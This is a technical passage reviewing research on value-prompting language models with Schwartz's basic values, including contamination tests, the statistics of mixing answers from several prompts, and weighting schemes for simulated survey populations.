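A value prompt can consist of little more than the name of the value. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) tested such prompts on Wizard-Vicuna-13B, an open model without safety training. They had it continue 1,000 everyday dialogues with a short response that "aligns with the value", trying all ten of Schwartz's basic values on each dialogue. A separate classifier judged whether the last turn and the new response together expressed the value. The score rose from 0.57 with a neutral prompt to 0.83 with the value prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards keeping or adding the value and penalises losing it.

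The gain was uneven. Self-direction rose from 0.39 to 0.85, but conformity rose only from 0.44 to 0.54, perhaps because a short reply to a friend gives little opportunity to show restraint. The classifier is also imprecise, with an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.66 on its own test data. The experiment checked only the value in the prompt, so a model could do well on it without shifting the other values in the circle, as in the case where every correlation is −0.06.

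Each of Yehudai and colleagues' prompts has two parts. The power prompt begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then mentions social status, prestige, and control or dominance over people and resources. The other nine also follow Schwartz's definitions, and some add examples, such as "seeking daring adventures" for stimulation.

They also tested prompts that gave only the value's name. For this comparison they used yes-or-no statements about politics, ethics and personality, and grouped the ten values into the four ends of Schwartz's two dimensions. With full descriptions, the pattern of agreement for openness to change correlated negatively with the pattern for conservation, and the pattern for self-enhancement correlated negatively with the one for self-transcendence. With names alone, the four models whose results they show reproduced these negative correlations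 only in part. The names changed the answers, but less reliably in the directions the theory predicts.

This is the most direct evidence on wording, since the models and statements were the same and only the prompt changed. One likely reason for the difference is that words such as "power", "security" and "universalism" have many meanings, and the description specifies the one Schwartz intended. A description also makes the answer easier to infer. A model told that someone values control over resources can easily infer that being rich is important to this person. The phrases used by Rozen and colleagues fall between value names and descriptions, since most describe a concrete aim in everyday words without naming the value.

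In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince of Lancaster University wrote persona prompts that combined each value's name with three descriptive words. They also reversed each prompt, so that one persona values stimulation, for example, and another does not. Adding a neutral persona made 21 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini answered the 57-item questionnaire 300 times under each.

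Personas that valued conformity, tradition or security gave similar answers to those that did *not* value stimulation or self-direction. The persona that valued power gave similar answers to those that did not value benevolence or universalism. The cosine model predicts this, because changing $A$ to $-A$ has the same effect as moving the prompt to the opposite side of the circle.

Hyland and colleagues used a statistical method that looks for the view in which the personas separate best, so clear separation alone is not surprising. The order of the personas is more informative, because the method does not push neighbours on Schwartz's circle together. The researchers also report very large test statistics for the shift in each value, but these are partly due to how little the 300 answers to one prompt vary.

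The descriptive words in the prompts came from a dictionary database and an automatic measure of similarity, and some are odd. The person who values hedonism is "characterised by moral philosophy, ethical motive, sexual activity", and the one who does not value power by "weakness, knowledge, fairy". The hedonism prompt still raised hedonism well above its level under the neutral persona, so the model seems to have responded to the value's name despite the description. This fits poorly with the weak results for names alone in the study by Yehudai and colleagues, though the two studies used different models and tests.

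Some prompts failed. The persona that did not value achievement, whose prompt included the words "state, incapable, stupid", gave answers that were nearly all at the bottom of the scale. The persona that valued security still scored below the human median on societal security, and the one that did not value security scored above the median on personal security. A prompt can therefore move a value in the intended direction from the model's neutral answers without reaching the human level.

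The way the items are presented also affects how consistent the answers are. Hyland and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same prompt 300 times and checked whether its answers to items for the same value rose and fell together from run to run. When the model received all 57 items at once, 16 of the 19 values passed the usual threshold for this consistency. Only 13 passed when the items were shuffled, and none passed when each item had its own conversation.

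They conclude that the model needs context to reason coherently about values, but there is a simpler explanation. Separate conversations under one fixed prompt share nothing that could make a whole run score high or low on a value, so chance alone would produce a consistency near zero. But in one long answer, the model's first ratings can influence the later ones. Some of the coherence in these experiments may come from this carry-over, which also means that the noise is not fully independent from item to item, although the calculation above assumes it is.

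A value prompt can itself supply the common element. When Rozen and colleagues gave the two Llama models the items one after another instead of all at once, value prompts still produced the lowest errors, between 0.14 and 0.18.

### Whether models are acting out a theory they have read

Schwartz's papers and questionnaires are widely available online, and the models have very probably trained on them. A circular map might then show only that a model can reproduce the theory from its training data, either because it memorized the questionnaire or because it learned which values the theory places next to each other.

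*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured what 21 models know about four psychological questionnaires, including the 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire but not the 57-item version that Rozen and colleagues used.

Given only the questionnaire's name and an item's number, the models wrote sentences whose similarity to the true item averaged 0.37. A short definition of the value the item measures scores 0.41 by the same method, so on average the models recalled the items no better than someone who knew only the definitions. In another test, they filled in a missing keyword correctly in 57 per cent of items, compared with 31 to 35 per cent for the other three questionnaires. This suggests some familiarity with the wording, unless the missing words were easier to guess.

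The models did much better at matching items to values, with an F1 score of 0.91. They could also pick the answer that would produce a requested score, with an average error of 0.35 points, compared with about 2.2 for random choice. Han and colleagues count all this as contamination by training data. But a reader who had never heard of Schwartz could also work out that wanting to be rich has to do with power, so these two results do not distinguish memory from understanding.

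Memory of the questionnaires' wording does not explain the differences between models either. Llama 3.1 70B was the worst of the 21 models at reproducing items, with an average similarity of 0.10 across the four questionnaires. Yet in the experiment by Rozen and colleagues, its errors with value prompts were 0.10, as low as any model's. Memorization is a greater concern for newer models such as GPT-5, which had an average similarity of 0.56 and filled in 79 per cent of the missing keywords.

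It is harder to rule out that a model knows the theory. Han and colleagues did not ask models which values conflict, and a model that knew this would not need to remember any items. The results of Yehudai and colleagues are some evidence against mere recitation. They used yes-or-no statements from a collection for testing the behaviour of language models, with topics as remote from the questionnaire as an interest in sports, and opposing values still produced opposing patterns of agreement. A model would have to apply the theory to material that Schwartz's papers do not cover. But psychologists have published a good deal on how values relate to politics and personality, and a model may have been trained on that too.

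The weaker results for bare names don't settle whether the models are retrieving Schwartz's theory. The names are the theory's own terms, so a name alone might be enough to prompt retrieval. But a description taken almost word for word from Schwartz is an even better cue, so retrieval could also explain why the names produce weaker results.

Rozen and colleagues think models may have learned the pattern from ordinary text in which people express their values, or during later training, and they suggest comparing saved versions of a model from different stages. Another useful test would be to examine a model's map where human data depart from the ideal circle. If the model is reproducing the textbook theory, its map should be closer to the theory than to the human data there.

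The origin of the pattern may not matter much for an assistant or a simulated survey, as long as the answers are right. It matters a lot for psychologists who want to try out hypotheses on simulated respondents, one of the uses that Rozen and colleagues propose. If a model learned from Schwartz's papers that achievement conflicts with benevolence, finding this conflict in its answers is not new evidence that it exists in people.

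## How answers from several prompts are combined

A mixture combines the response distributions from several prompts. If prompt $v$ has the weight $w_v$, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1, the share of answers on option $k$ is

$$p(k) = \sum_v w_v\,p_v(k)$$

where $p_v(k)$ is the probability of option $k$ under prompt $v$. Yehudai and colleagues build their simulated populations this way from ten value prompts and the unprompted model. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, use the same formula with persona prompts, not value prompts, to imitate the people who write film and restaurant reviews. Choosing the weights is a problem of its own, but the arithmetic of mixing is the same for any weights.

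### Drawing, averaging, voting and multiplying

Suppose a survey asks how important it is to keep religious customs, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). A model answers it under a tradition prompt, under a self-direction prompt and with no prompt, with these invented probabilities:

| Source of the answers | Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition prompt | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
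| Self-direction prompt | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Unprompted model | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Mixture | | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 3.0 |

There are at least five ways to combine the three sets of answers, and only two of them give the mixture.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Draw a prompt, then an answer | Answers whose shares approach 18, 13, 38, 13 and 18 per cent |
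| Average the answer probabilities | Exactly 18, 13, 38, 13 and 18 per cent |
| Average the scores | 3.0 |
| Take a majority vote | Option 3 |
| Multiply the probabilities | 100 per cent on option 3 |

The most literal way to build a population is by drawing, in which software picks a prompt at random according to the weights, gets one answer from the model with that prompt, and repeats.

Averaging the probabilities gives the same distribution without the random error of sampling. Abels and colleagues do this across personas built from people's survey answers about values. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) does it with small models trained on text from different political communities. Each small model comments on the question, the main model answers once per comment, and the answer probabilities are weighted by population shares, such as the proportion of registered Democrats. Bang and colleagues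 had no access to GPT-6.1 Sol's probabilities, so they had to sample its answers. Averaging produces answer shares for each question but no individual respondents, which is a problem when correlations between questions matter.

Averaging the scores gives 3.0, which is the right mean for this population but leaves out the distribution.

In a vote, each prompt gives its full weight to its most likely answer. Option 5 gets 0.3, option 1 gets 0.3 and option 3 wins with 0.4. Voting suits arithmetic problems, which have one right answer and mistakes spread across many wrong ones. For opinions, it discards every minority answer, and the result can jump. If the weights change to 0.36 for tradition, 0.34 for self-direction and 0.30 for the unprompted model, the winner changes from option 3 to option 5, although the average score only moves from 3.0 to 3.03.

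Multiplying the probabilities, or logarithmic pooling, is the least obvious of the five. The formula is

$$p(k) \propto \prod_v p_v(k)^{w_v}$$

A single zero makes the product zero, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls a veto. In the example, the tradition prompt rules out options 1 and 2 and the self-direction prompt rules out 4 and 5, so only option 3 is left.

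Multiplying probabilities has a good reputation in forecasting, where experts have evidence about the same fact. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example about a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert all but rules out the first bed, another all but rules out the second, and each divides the remaining probability evenly between the other two beds. Averaging puts about 50 per cent on the third bed, while multiplying puts 94.6 per cent there, which is far more sensible given that each expert seems to know something. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes this method, logarithmic pooling, as averaging the experts' evidence. The tradition prompt and the self-direction prompt, however, stand for two people who disagree, so the first person's distaste for an option is no reason to think that the second won't choose it.

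Logarithmic pooling is also sensitive to small changes in probabilities near zero. If every option in the example is given a probability of at least 1 per cent under every prompt, with the increase taken from each prompt's most likely option, the mixture changes by less than one percentage point on every option. But the logarithmic pool's probability for option 3 falls from 100 per cent to about 52 per cent. Researchers who estimate probabilities by sampling will often have this problem, because an option with a true probability of 1 per cent fails to appear in 100 draws more than a third of the time, and its estimated probability is then zero.

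### How much of the spread comes from the prompts

The variance of a mixture has two parts. If $m_v$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the mean and variance of the answers under prompt $v$, and $m$ is the mean of the mixture, then

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_v w_v\sigma_v^2 + \sum_v w_v(m_v-m)^2$$

The first sum is the average variance within prompts. In the example, the variances are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.20, and their weighted average is 0.35. The second sum is the variance between prompts. The tradition and self-direction means each lie 1.5 points from the overall mean, which gives 2 × 0.3 × 1.5² = 1.35. The total variance is therefore 1.70, and almost four fifths of it comes from changing the prompt. Sampling the unprompted model more often would not raise its variance above 0.20.

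Adding prompts therefore helps only if their mean answers differ or if each prompt's answers are more varied. Pooling ten prompts with the same narrow distribution of answers produces that same distribution. The same problem occurs in forecasting. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites work showing that a pool of overconfident experts can stay overconfident if the experts are too similar.

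*Answering the persona, not the person* estimates how much of the variance in models' answers comes from the persona and how much from repeated sampling. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 14,000 personas, each copied from one respondent in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with that respondent's own. The personas combined demographic attributes with personal values, so the results don't isolate the effect of value prompts. Among people, these attributes accounted for 19 per cent of the variance in answers. Among the simulated respondents, they accounted for variance equal to 62 per cent (Gemini) and 47 per cent (GPT-5-mini) of the human total. Repeated answers under the same persona varied little, with a variance about 12 per cent as large as the variance that the attributes leave unexplained in people.

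From the paper's figures, Gemini's answers varied about 89 per cent as much as people's overall, but this fairly close match hides two opposite errors. The differences between personas were more than three times too large, and repeated answers under one persona barely differed. Simulated people with the same attributes therefore rarely disagree, although real people with the same attributes often do. A mixture can match the overall spread of human answers and still get the variation within and between groups wrong, which distorts correlations and any comparison between groups.

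### Fixed quotas instead of random draws

A researcher who wants 100 answers from three prompts weighted 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 can draw a prompt at random 100 times, using the weights as probabilities, or run the prompts 30, 30 and 40 times. Random drawing might produce 37 answers from a traditionalist prompt in one sample and 24 in the next, which would shift the average score. Fixing the number of runs per prompt, which survey statisticians call proportional stratification, removes this source of error.

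With random draws, the average of $n$ answers has variance $\sigma^2/n$, which is 1.70/100 = 0.0170 here. With quotas, only the variance within prompts remains, which gives 0.35/100 = 0.0035. Random sampling would need about 486 answers to estimate the mean as precisely as 100 answers with quotas.

Reading the probabilities instead of sampling answers removes the error within prompts but leaves the error between them. The table gives the variance of the estimated mean for 100 prompts or answers.

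| | Answers sampled | Probabilities read |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts drawn at random | 0.0170 | 0.0135 |
| Prompts in fixed quotas | 0.0035 | 0 |

If repeated answers under one prompt hardly vary, as in *Answering the persona, not the person*, quotas remove nearly all of the sampling error and reading the probabilities removes very little. Quotas help less when estimating the share of people who choose a given option. For option 5 in the example, they reduce the standard error from 3.8 to 2.7 percentage points.

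Quotas require a short list of prompts. Abels and colleagues instead build each persona from one sampled survey respondent, so nearly every prompt is different and the sampling error from drawing prompts remains. Their predictions of national averages improved quickly over the first few personas and then levelled off, as one would expect if the sampling error shrinks as personas are added while the model's own errors about the country stay the same size.

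Yehudai and colleagues ran every prompt 100 times, then used weighted sampling to draw simulated populations of 500 respondents from the stored runs. This lets them change the weights without running the prompts again. But a prompt with half the weight supplies about 250 of the 500 respondents from only 100 different runs, so many of them are duplicates. Drawing larger populations from the same runs would not make the result more certain.

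Random draws are better for some purposes. A psychologist who wants to know how much the results of a 100-person study would vary between samples needs the variation that quotas remove. Quotas also only make the estimate of the mixture more precise, without bringing the mixture any closer to real people.

### Why a prompt must stay fixed across a questionnaire

Now suppose the survey has a second question about customs, to which the model gives the same three distributions. The software can draw one prompt per simulated respondent and keep it for both questions, or it can draw a new prompt for each question. The two methods give exactly the same mixture on each question.

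The correlations are another matter. For two questions $X$ and $Y$ with means $m^X_v$ and $m^Y_v$ under prompt $v$, the covariance across respondents with fixed prompts is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y) = \sum_v w_v(m^X_v-m^X)(m^Y_v-m^Y) + \sum_v w_v\operatorname{Cov}_v(X,Y)$$

The first sum, which is 1.35 here, measures whether prompts that raise one answer also raise the other. The second is the covariance among runs of the same prompt, and it is zero if the model answers each question in a separate conversation. The correlation is therefore 1.35/1.70, or 0.79. If the software draws a new prompt for each question, both sums and the correlation are zero. A respondent who calls custom extremely important in one answer is then as likely as any other respondent to call it worthless in the next.

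Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of whether the items of a scale belong together, makes the damage visible. If $r$ items have an average variance of $V$, and pairs of them have an average covariance of $C$, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{rC}{V+(r-1)C}$$

Alpha for the two questions about customs is 0.89 with fixed prompts. It is 0 with a new prompt for each question, because the answers are then independent and have no covariance.

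Statistical baselines in two of the survey studies show what happens when answers are drawn independently. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested a simulator that draws every item separately from the human response distribution, without a language model. It was their strongest baseline on distributions and their weakest on correlations. Bang and colleagues drew each answer from the human distribution within the respondent's political party, so only party linked a respondent's answers to each other. On one American survey, correlations between unrelated issues were half the human level, and test-retest reliability was 13 per cent of the human level.

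Holding a description fixed does not guarantee realistic correlations, though, because the description can only supply the information it contains. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained models on real answers to the 21 value items of the European Social Survey. They gave the models each respondent's background, such as age and education, but no stated values. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on countries that were not in its training data.

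| Method | Error in response distributions | Error in Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Each item answered separately | 0.014 | 0.493 |
| Items answered in order, with earlier answers in view | 0.045 | 0.089 |
| Whole questionnaires, reweighted | 0.014 | 0.028 |

When the model answered each item separately, it matched the distribution of each item well but missed alpha by nearly half of its normal range, even though each respondent's background stayed the same. Age and education predict values too weakly to make a respondent's answers fit together. Letting the model see its earlier answers fixed most of this but made the distributions worse. Huang and colleagues' own method has the model fill in 16 complete questionnaires per respondent, then adjusts how often each one enters the population until every item has the right distribution. This preserves the links between answers because no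 individual answer is edited.

The same principle holds for mixtures of value prompts. Each weight belongs to a respondent and applies to the whole questionnaire, because the same people answer every question. Weights that changed from item to item would not correspond to any population. Bui and colleagues let the weights change with the input, reasoning that critics write more of the reviews of an art-house film and casual viewers more of those of an action film. This is right for reviews, since different people review each film.

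When Yehudai and colleagues correlate values with behaviour, the models answer the values questionnaire and the behaviour questionnaires separately. The two sets of answers share only the prompt, so any correlation between them must come from the first sum in the formula.

### What no choice of weights can produce

A mixture is a weighted average of the prompts' answer distributions. The mixtures that different weights can produce form the convex hull of those distributions. With three prompts, the hull is a triangle with one prompt's distribution at each corner, and no weighting can produce a distribution outside it.

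The three prompts in the example cannot be combined to match a population in which 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent of people choose options 1 to 5, even though this distribution is symmetrical and peaks in the middle. Options 2 and 4 together make up 40 per cent of the population's answers, but only 30 per cent under the tradition prompt, 30 per cent under the self-direction prompt and 20 per cent without a prompt, so no weighted average of the three can exceed 30 per cent. The weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 leave a total variation of 0.16. The best possible weights, about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43, reduce it only to 0.14, and drawing more answers would not reduce it further.

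Suppose we add a milder tradition prompt that gives (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1) and a milder self-direction prompt that gives the mirror image. An exact match is then possible, with weights of about 13 per cent on each strong prompt, 22 per cent on each mild one and 30 per cent on the unprompted model. A new prompt enlarges the hull only if its answer distribution lies outside it.

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, turn this into a general condition. They call a population's preferences learnable if every average of human answers lies within the convex hull of the answers that the model can give under some prompt. They prove that this holds for populations exactly when it holds for individuals, meaning that some mixture of prompts can reproduce each person's answers. This is a weaker requirement than imitating people one by one, which takes a prompt that answers like each of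 them. A mixture can work even when no such prompts exist, just as no single row of the example produces the distribution in the last row.

Other simulations used target populations built from simulated respondents, so the right answer was known. Pools with too little variety failed to recover the target, while pools with too much did only slightly worse than pools with the right amount. The prompts combined demographics, ideology, values and other attributes, but the geometry doesn't depend on what the prompts contain.

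The condition gets harder to meet with each added question, because the same set of weights must fit every question. Yehudai and colleagues use eleven sources, which leaves ten weights free to vary, but the response distributions of a 40-item questionnaire with six options per item contain 200 free numbers. An exact match on all of them is very unlikely, so in practice researchers can only aim for a close one.

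Adding more prompts of the same kind does not necessarily help. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a personality questionnaire under 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, political leaning and hobbies. They measured coverage, the share of real respondents whose answers, compared across all 44 items at once, were close to those of at least one simulated respondent. Coverage ranged from 6 to 80 per cent. As they raised the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, it grew slowly and stayed well below the human level. One role-playing model, CoSER-Llama-8B, used only options 1, 3 and 5 of a five-point scale and chose 3 in 84 per cent of cases, so no weighting of its personas can produce answers of 2 or 4.

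Even a perfect match on the response distribution does not show which prompts produced it. Wang and colleagues show that if matching people one by one works, other sets of prompts and weights will work too. In the example, the tradition and self-direction prompts could be replaced with a single prompt, weighted 0.6, for a person torn between the two values whose answer distribution is (0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.15, 0.3). The combined distribution stays exactly the same. However, both prompts in the new mixture have a mean of 3.0, so the variance between prompts drops from 1.35 to 0, and the correlation between the two questions about customs drops from 0.79 to 0. A good fit to the answers is therefore weak evidence that the weights resemble the shares of people who hold each value.

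The last limit concerns agreement. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the options:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p(k)\log_2 p(k)$$

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 2.32 bits when five options are equally common. The entropy of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of the entropies of its parts. In the example, that average is 1.15 bits and the mixture's entropy is 2.19 bits.

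Researchers usually want this, because models give the same answer too often, but it is a drawback on questions where people nearly agree. If 95 per cent of a population chose option 3, the three prompts could reach at most 80 per cent, by putting all the weight on the unprompted model. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves a similar result for forecasts, with an example in which the truth has a variance of 1 and the forecasts have variances of 2, 3 and so on, so no average of them has a variance below 2.

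Language models can also answer the same question inconsistently. Bang and colleagues measured how often two answers from the same respondent to the same question fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. This happened 8.1 per cent of the time for people asked ten days apart, and between 15 and 18 per cent of the time for Qwen3.8-27B with the usual kinds of persona prompt, even though they had tuned the settings partly for consistency. Mixing cannot remove this noise, so they sharpen each persona's distribution before pooling.

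## Weighting prompts by how common each dominant value is

Far more people put the welfare of family and friends first than put power first, so a pool with equal numbers of answers from all ten value prompts overrepresents power. An obvious correction is to weight each prompt by the share of people for whom that value is dominant, meaning it clearly outranks their other values. Yehudai and colleagues tested whether this weighting brings a simulated population's value structure closer to the human one.

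The researchers gave seven models the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire under each of the ten value prompts and with no value prompt, at a temperature of 0.7. They then drew populations under five weighting schemes and compared each population's map of values with the human map.

### Five ways to set the weights

Let $p_v$ be the share of people whose dominant value is $v$, and $p_\emptyset$ the share who have no dominant value, which Yehudai and colleagues put at about 53 per cent. The uniform scheme uses neither share and gives every prompt a weight of 0.1. Three other schemes use the human shares but differ in how they handle the 53 per cent with no dominant value.

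H-Norm leaves these people out and scales up everyone else:

$$w_v = \frac{p_v}{1-p_\emptyset}$$

H-Even divides them equally among the ten prompts:

$$w_v = p_v + \frac{p_\emptyset}{10}$$

H-NP, short for "no priming", hands them to the unprompted model:

$$w_v = p_v, \qquad w_\emptyset = p_\emptyset$$

The paper does not print the ten shares it used, so the table works out the weights for two invented ones.

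| Scheme | Weight if 12 per cent hold the value | Weight if 1 per cent hold it | Weight of the unprompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| H-Norm | 0.255 | 0.021 | 0 |
| H-Even | 0.173 | 0.063 | 0 |
| H-NP | 0.120 | 0.010 | 0.530 |

H-Norm and H-NP keep the 12 to 1 ratio between the two values, while H-Even reduces it to less than 3 to 1. H-Even blends 47 per cent H-Norm with 53 per cent uniform weighting.

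The model-specific scheme doesn't use human shares at all. For each prompt, it takes the correlations between values across that prompt's own 100 runs and measures how well they match the human correlations. If $s_v$ is the result, the weight is

$$w_v = \frac{s_v}{\sum_k s_k}$$

so a prompt with a match of 0.6 gets twice the weight of one with 0.3. This is an odd basis for weighting, since most of the structure in a pool comes from differences between prompts, which $s_v$ does not measure. A prompt whose correlations ran opposite to the human ones would even get a negative weight.

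### The scores

The table gives the similarity between the simulated and human maps, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Uniform | H-Norm | H-Even | H-NP | Model-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 78.2 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.6 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.5 | 80.9 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.4 | 85.8 | 86.6 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
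| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.7 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.8 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Average | 79.4 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 78.8 |

H-NP has the best score for six of the seven models, and H-Norm has the best score for the seventh, Mixtral. The model-specific scheme comes last on average, even though it uses the human correlations to set its weights.

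The choice of weighting scheme matters less than the choice of model. Average scores differ by 4 points across schemes and by about 12 across models. Mixtral with uniform weights scores higher than GPT-OSS-120B with any weights. Newer or larger models are not reliably better.

Comparing H-NP with H-Even is the fairest test of the unprompted model. Both use the same human shares for 47 per cent of the pool, and they differ only in the other 53 per cent, which comes from the unprompted model in H-NP and from an even mix of value prompts in H-Even. H-NP does better on all seven models, but only by about 1 point on average, and by 0.1 and 0.2 points on two of them. So most of H-NP's 3.4-point lead over uniform weights comes from the human shares rather than the unprompted model.

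The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. A lead on all seven models is unlikely to be luck if the models are independent, but two are from the Llama family, two are from the GPT-OSS family, and all were compared with the same human map. Uniform weights do slightly better on the study's behaviour questionnaires.

### Where the 53 per cent comes from

The human shares come from *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020), which proposes describing a country by how many people hold each set of priorities instead of by its average citizen. It uses the answers of about 92,000 people in 30 countries to the 21 value items in the 2012 and 2014 rounds of the European Social Survey.

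Witte and colleagues could not assign about 30 per cent of respondents to any of the ten values. This share ranged from 18.7 per cent in Sweden to 54.0 per cent in Israel, and it exceeded half only in Israel and Hungary. The figure of 53.0 per cent appears once, for Hungary in 2014, so the study does not support it as a general figure. Yehudai and colleagues write "up to 53%" when they introduce the number, but then use it as the weight.

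The unassigned people may also still have a dominant value, because assignment depended on all ten of a person's value scores. Witte and colleagues used Schwartz's circle to draw up an ideal ranking for each value. The ranking for stimulation puts stimulation first, then its neighbours hedonism and self-direction, and so on round the circle to security, conformity and tradition, which tie for last place. The researchers correlated each person's ten centred scores with all ten ideal rankings and assigned the person to the best match if that correlation was at least 0.50. Everyone else went into an eleventh, non-classified group.

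This rule tests whether a person's priorities follow the circle, not whether one value stands out. Two invented people illustrate the difference. Their values are scored from 1 to 6, with higher scores meaning more important.

| | Stimulation | Hedonism, self-direction, achievement, universalism | Tradition, security | Power, benevolence, conformity | Correlation with the stimulation ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
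| Dana | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Erik | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.91 |

Dana rates stimulation two points above every other value, but the rule leaves her unclassified because her next-highest values are not where it requires them to be on the value circle. Erik rates stimulation only half a point above four other values, yet the rule classifies him as a stimulation type.

The threshold is also low. By an approximate calculation, about a third of people who rated the ten values at random would reach 0.50 with one of the rankings. Witte and colleagues also removed the clearest cases of people without a dominant value, the 354 respondents who had the same score on all ten values. They describe the non-classified as people whose preferences are "diffuse and non-systematically ordered", which suggests inconsistency more than balance.

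### Why adding the unprompted model might help

Yehudai and colleagues conclude that unprompted models best simulate people without a dominant value. But the unprompted model could improve the map without resembling these people.

Suppose a share $m$ of the pool comes from the unprompted model. Let $S_V$ be the table of covariances between values among the value-prompted respondents, $S_0$ the same table among the unprompted ones, and $d$ the list of gaps between the two groups' average scores. The covariances in the whole pool are

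$$S = (1-m)S_V + mS_0 + m(1-m)\,dd'$$

where $dd'$ is a table whose entry for values $j$ and $k$ is $d_jd_k$. This is the earlier split into variation within and between prompts, applied to two groups.

The first term shrinks all the covariances among value-prompted respondents by the same proportion. The term with $S_0$ adds the variation between unprompted runs. If the values vary independently across these runs, this term weakens every correlation but creates no new ones.

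The last term does create links. Suppose the value-prompted group averages half a point above the unprompted model on benevolence and universalism, and half a point below it on power. With $m = 0.53$, this adds 0.06 to the covariance between benevolence and universalism and subtracts 0.06 from the covariance between benevolence and power. Schwartz's theory predicts a positive link for the first pair and a negative link for the second, so the map improves. The multiplier $m(1-m)$ is largest at $m = 0.5$, so the term has almost its full effect at 0.53.

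Weighting prompts by human shares should produce gaps of this kind, since most of the weight falls on benevolence, universalism and the values next to them. But when these shares give nearly everyone in a pool a prompt for universalism or a value next to it, respondents hardly differ in how much they prefer universalism to power, a problem that the unprompted model can repair.

The cosine model of a value prompt's effect gives a rough estimate of how much each method flattens the circle of values, assuming that the ten values are evenly spaced and the unprompted model gives each value its usual score. With the Swedish shares for 2014, and ignoring noise, H-Norm makes the variance in the circle's narrowest direction about a third of that in its widest. H-NP raises this ratio to about three quarters, because the unprompted respondents rate universalism as less important than most of the others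 do. With the Hungarian shares, which include the 53 per cent, H-NP raises the ratio only from 76 to 83 per cent.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because uniform weights give a perfect circle in the cosine model yet score lower than H-NP. The human map may be somewhat flattened, or real prompts may depart from the cosine in ways that the unprompted model offsets.

The gap can also hide conflicts between values. If the value-prompted respondents rate *every* value one point higher than the unprompted model does, the last term adds about 0.25 to every covariance. With evenly weighted prompts that each raise their own value by a point, opposite values have a covariance of −0.5 before the unprompted model is added to the pool. Adding it raises the covariance to about +0.01, so the values no longer appear to conflict. Centring each respondent's scores would prevent this, but the paper's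 formulas do not include that step.

The covariance formula is exact, but using it to explain the scores is inference, because Yehudai and colleagues publish neither the covariances nor the gaps. A simple check would be to shift the unprompted model's scores so that their averages equal those of the value-prompted group, and redraw the map. If H-NP then lost its lead, that lead would have come from the gap between the groups.

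### Does the unprompted model lack a dominant value?

H-NP assumes that a model with no value prompt answers like a person with no dominant value. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave the same 40-item questionnaire to three of the seven models without a value prompt, though their Qwen3-235B may be a different release. The last column of the table shows the result of applying Witte and colleagues' rule to these scores, using ideal rankings rebuilt from distances on the circle.

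| Model | Highest scores | Lowest scores | Best-matching ideal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Benevolence 6.00, self-direction 6.00 | Power 1.00, achievement 2.25 | Universalism (0.74) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Benevolence 4.75, universalism 4.42 | Stimulation 1.33, achievement 1.38 | Universalism (0.84) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Benevolence 4.00, tradition 3.75 | Power 2.00, stimulation 2.50 | Benevolence (0.53) |

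None of the three models would fall into the non-classified group, although GPT-OSS-20B only narrowly avoids it. On average, then, these models have the kind of ordered priorities that the human group lacks. Qwen3-235B gives power the lowest possible score and benevolence the highest, so a benevolence prompt cannot raise its benevolence score.

Many models share this pattern. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from American and Chinese companies and found that they consistently favoured self-direction, universalism and benevolence over power, achievement and tradition. The value profiles of most pairs of models correlated above 0.85. Among 47 Americans, correlations between pairs of people ranged from strongly negative to nearly perfect.

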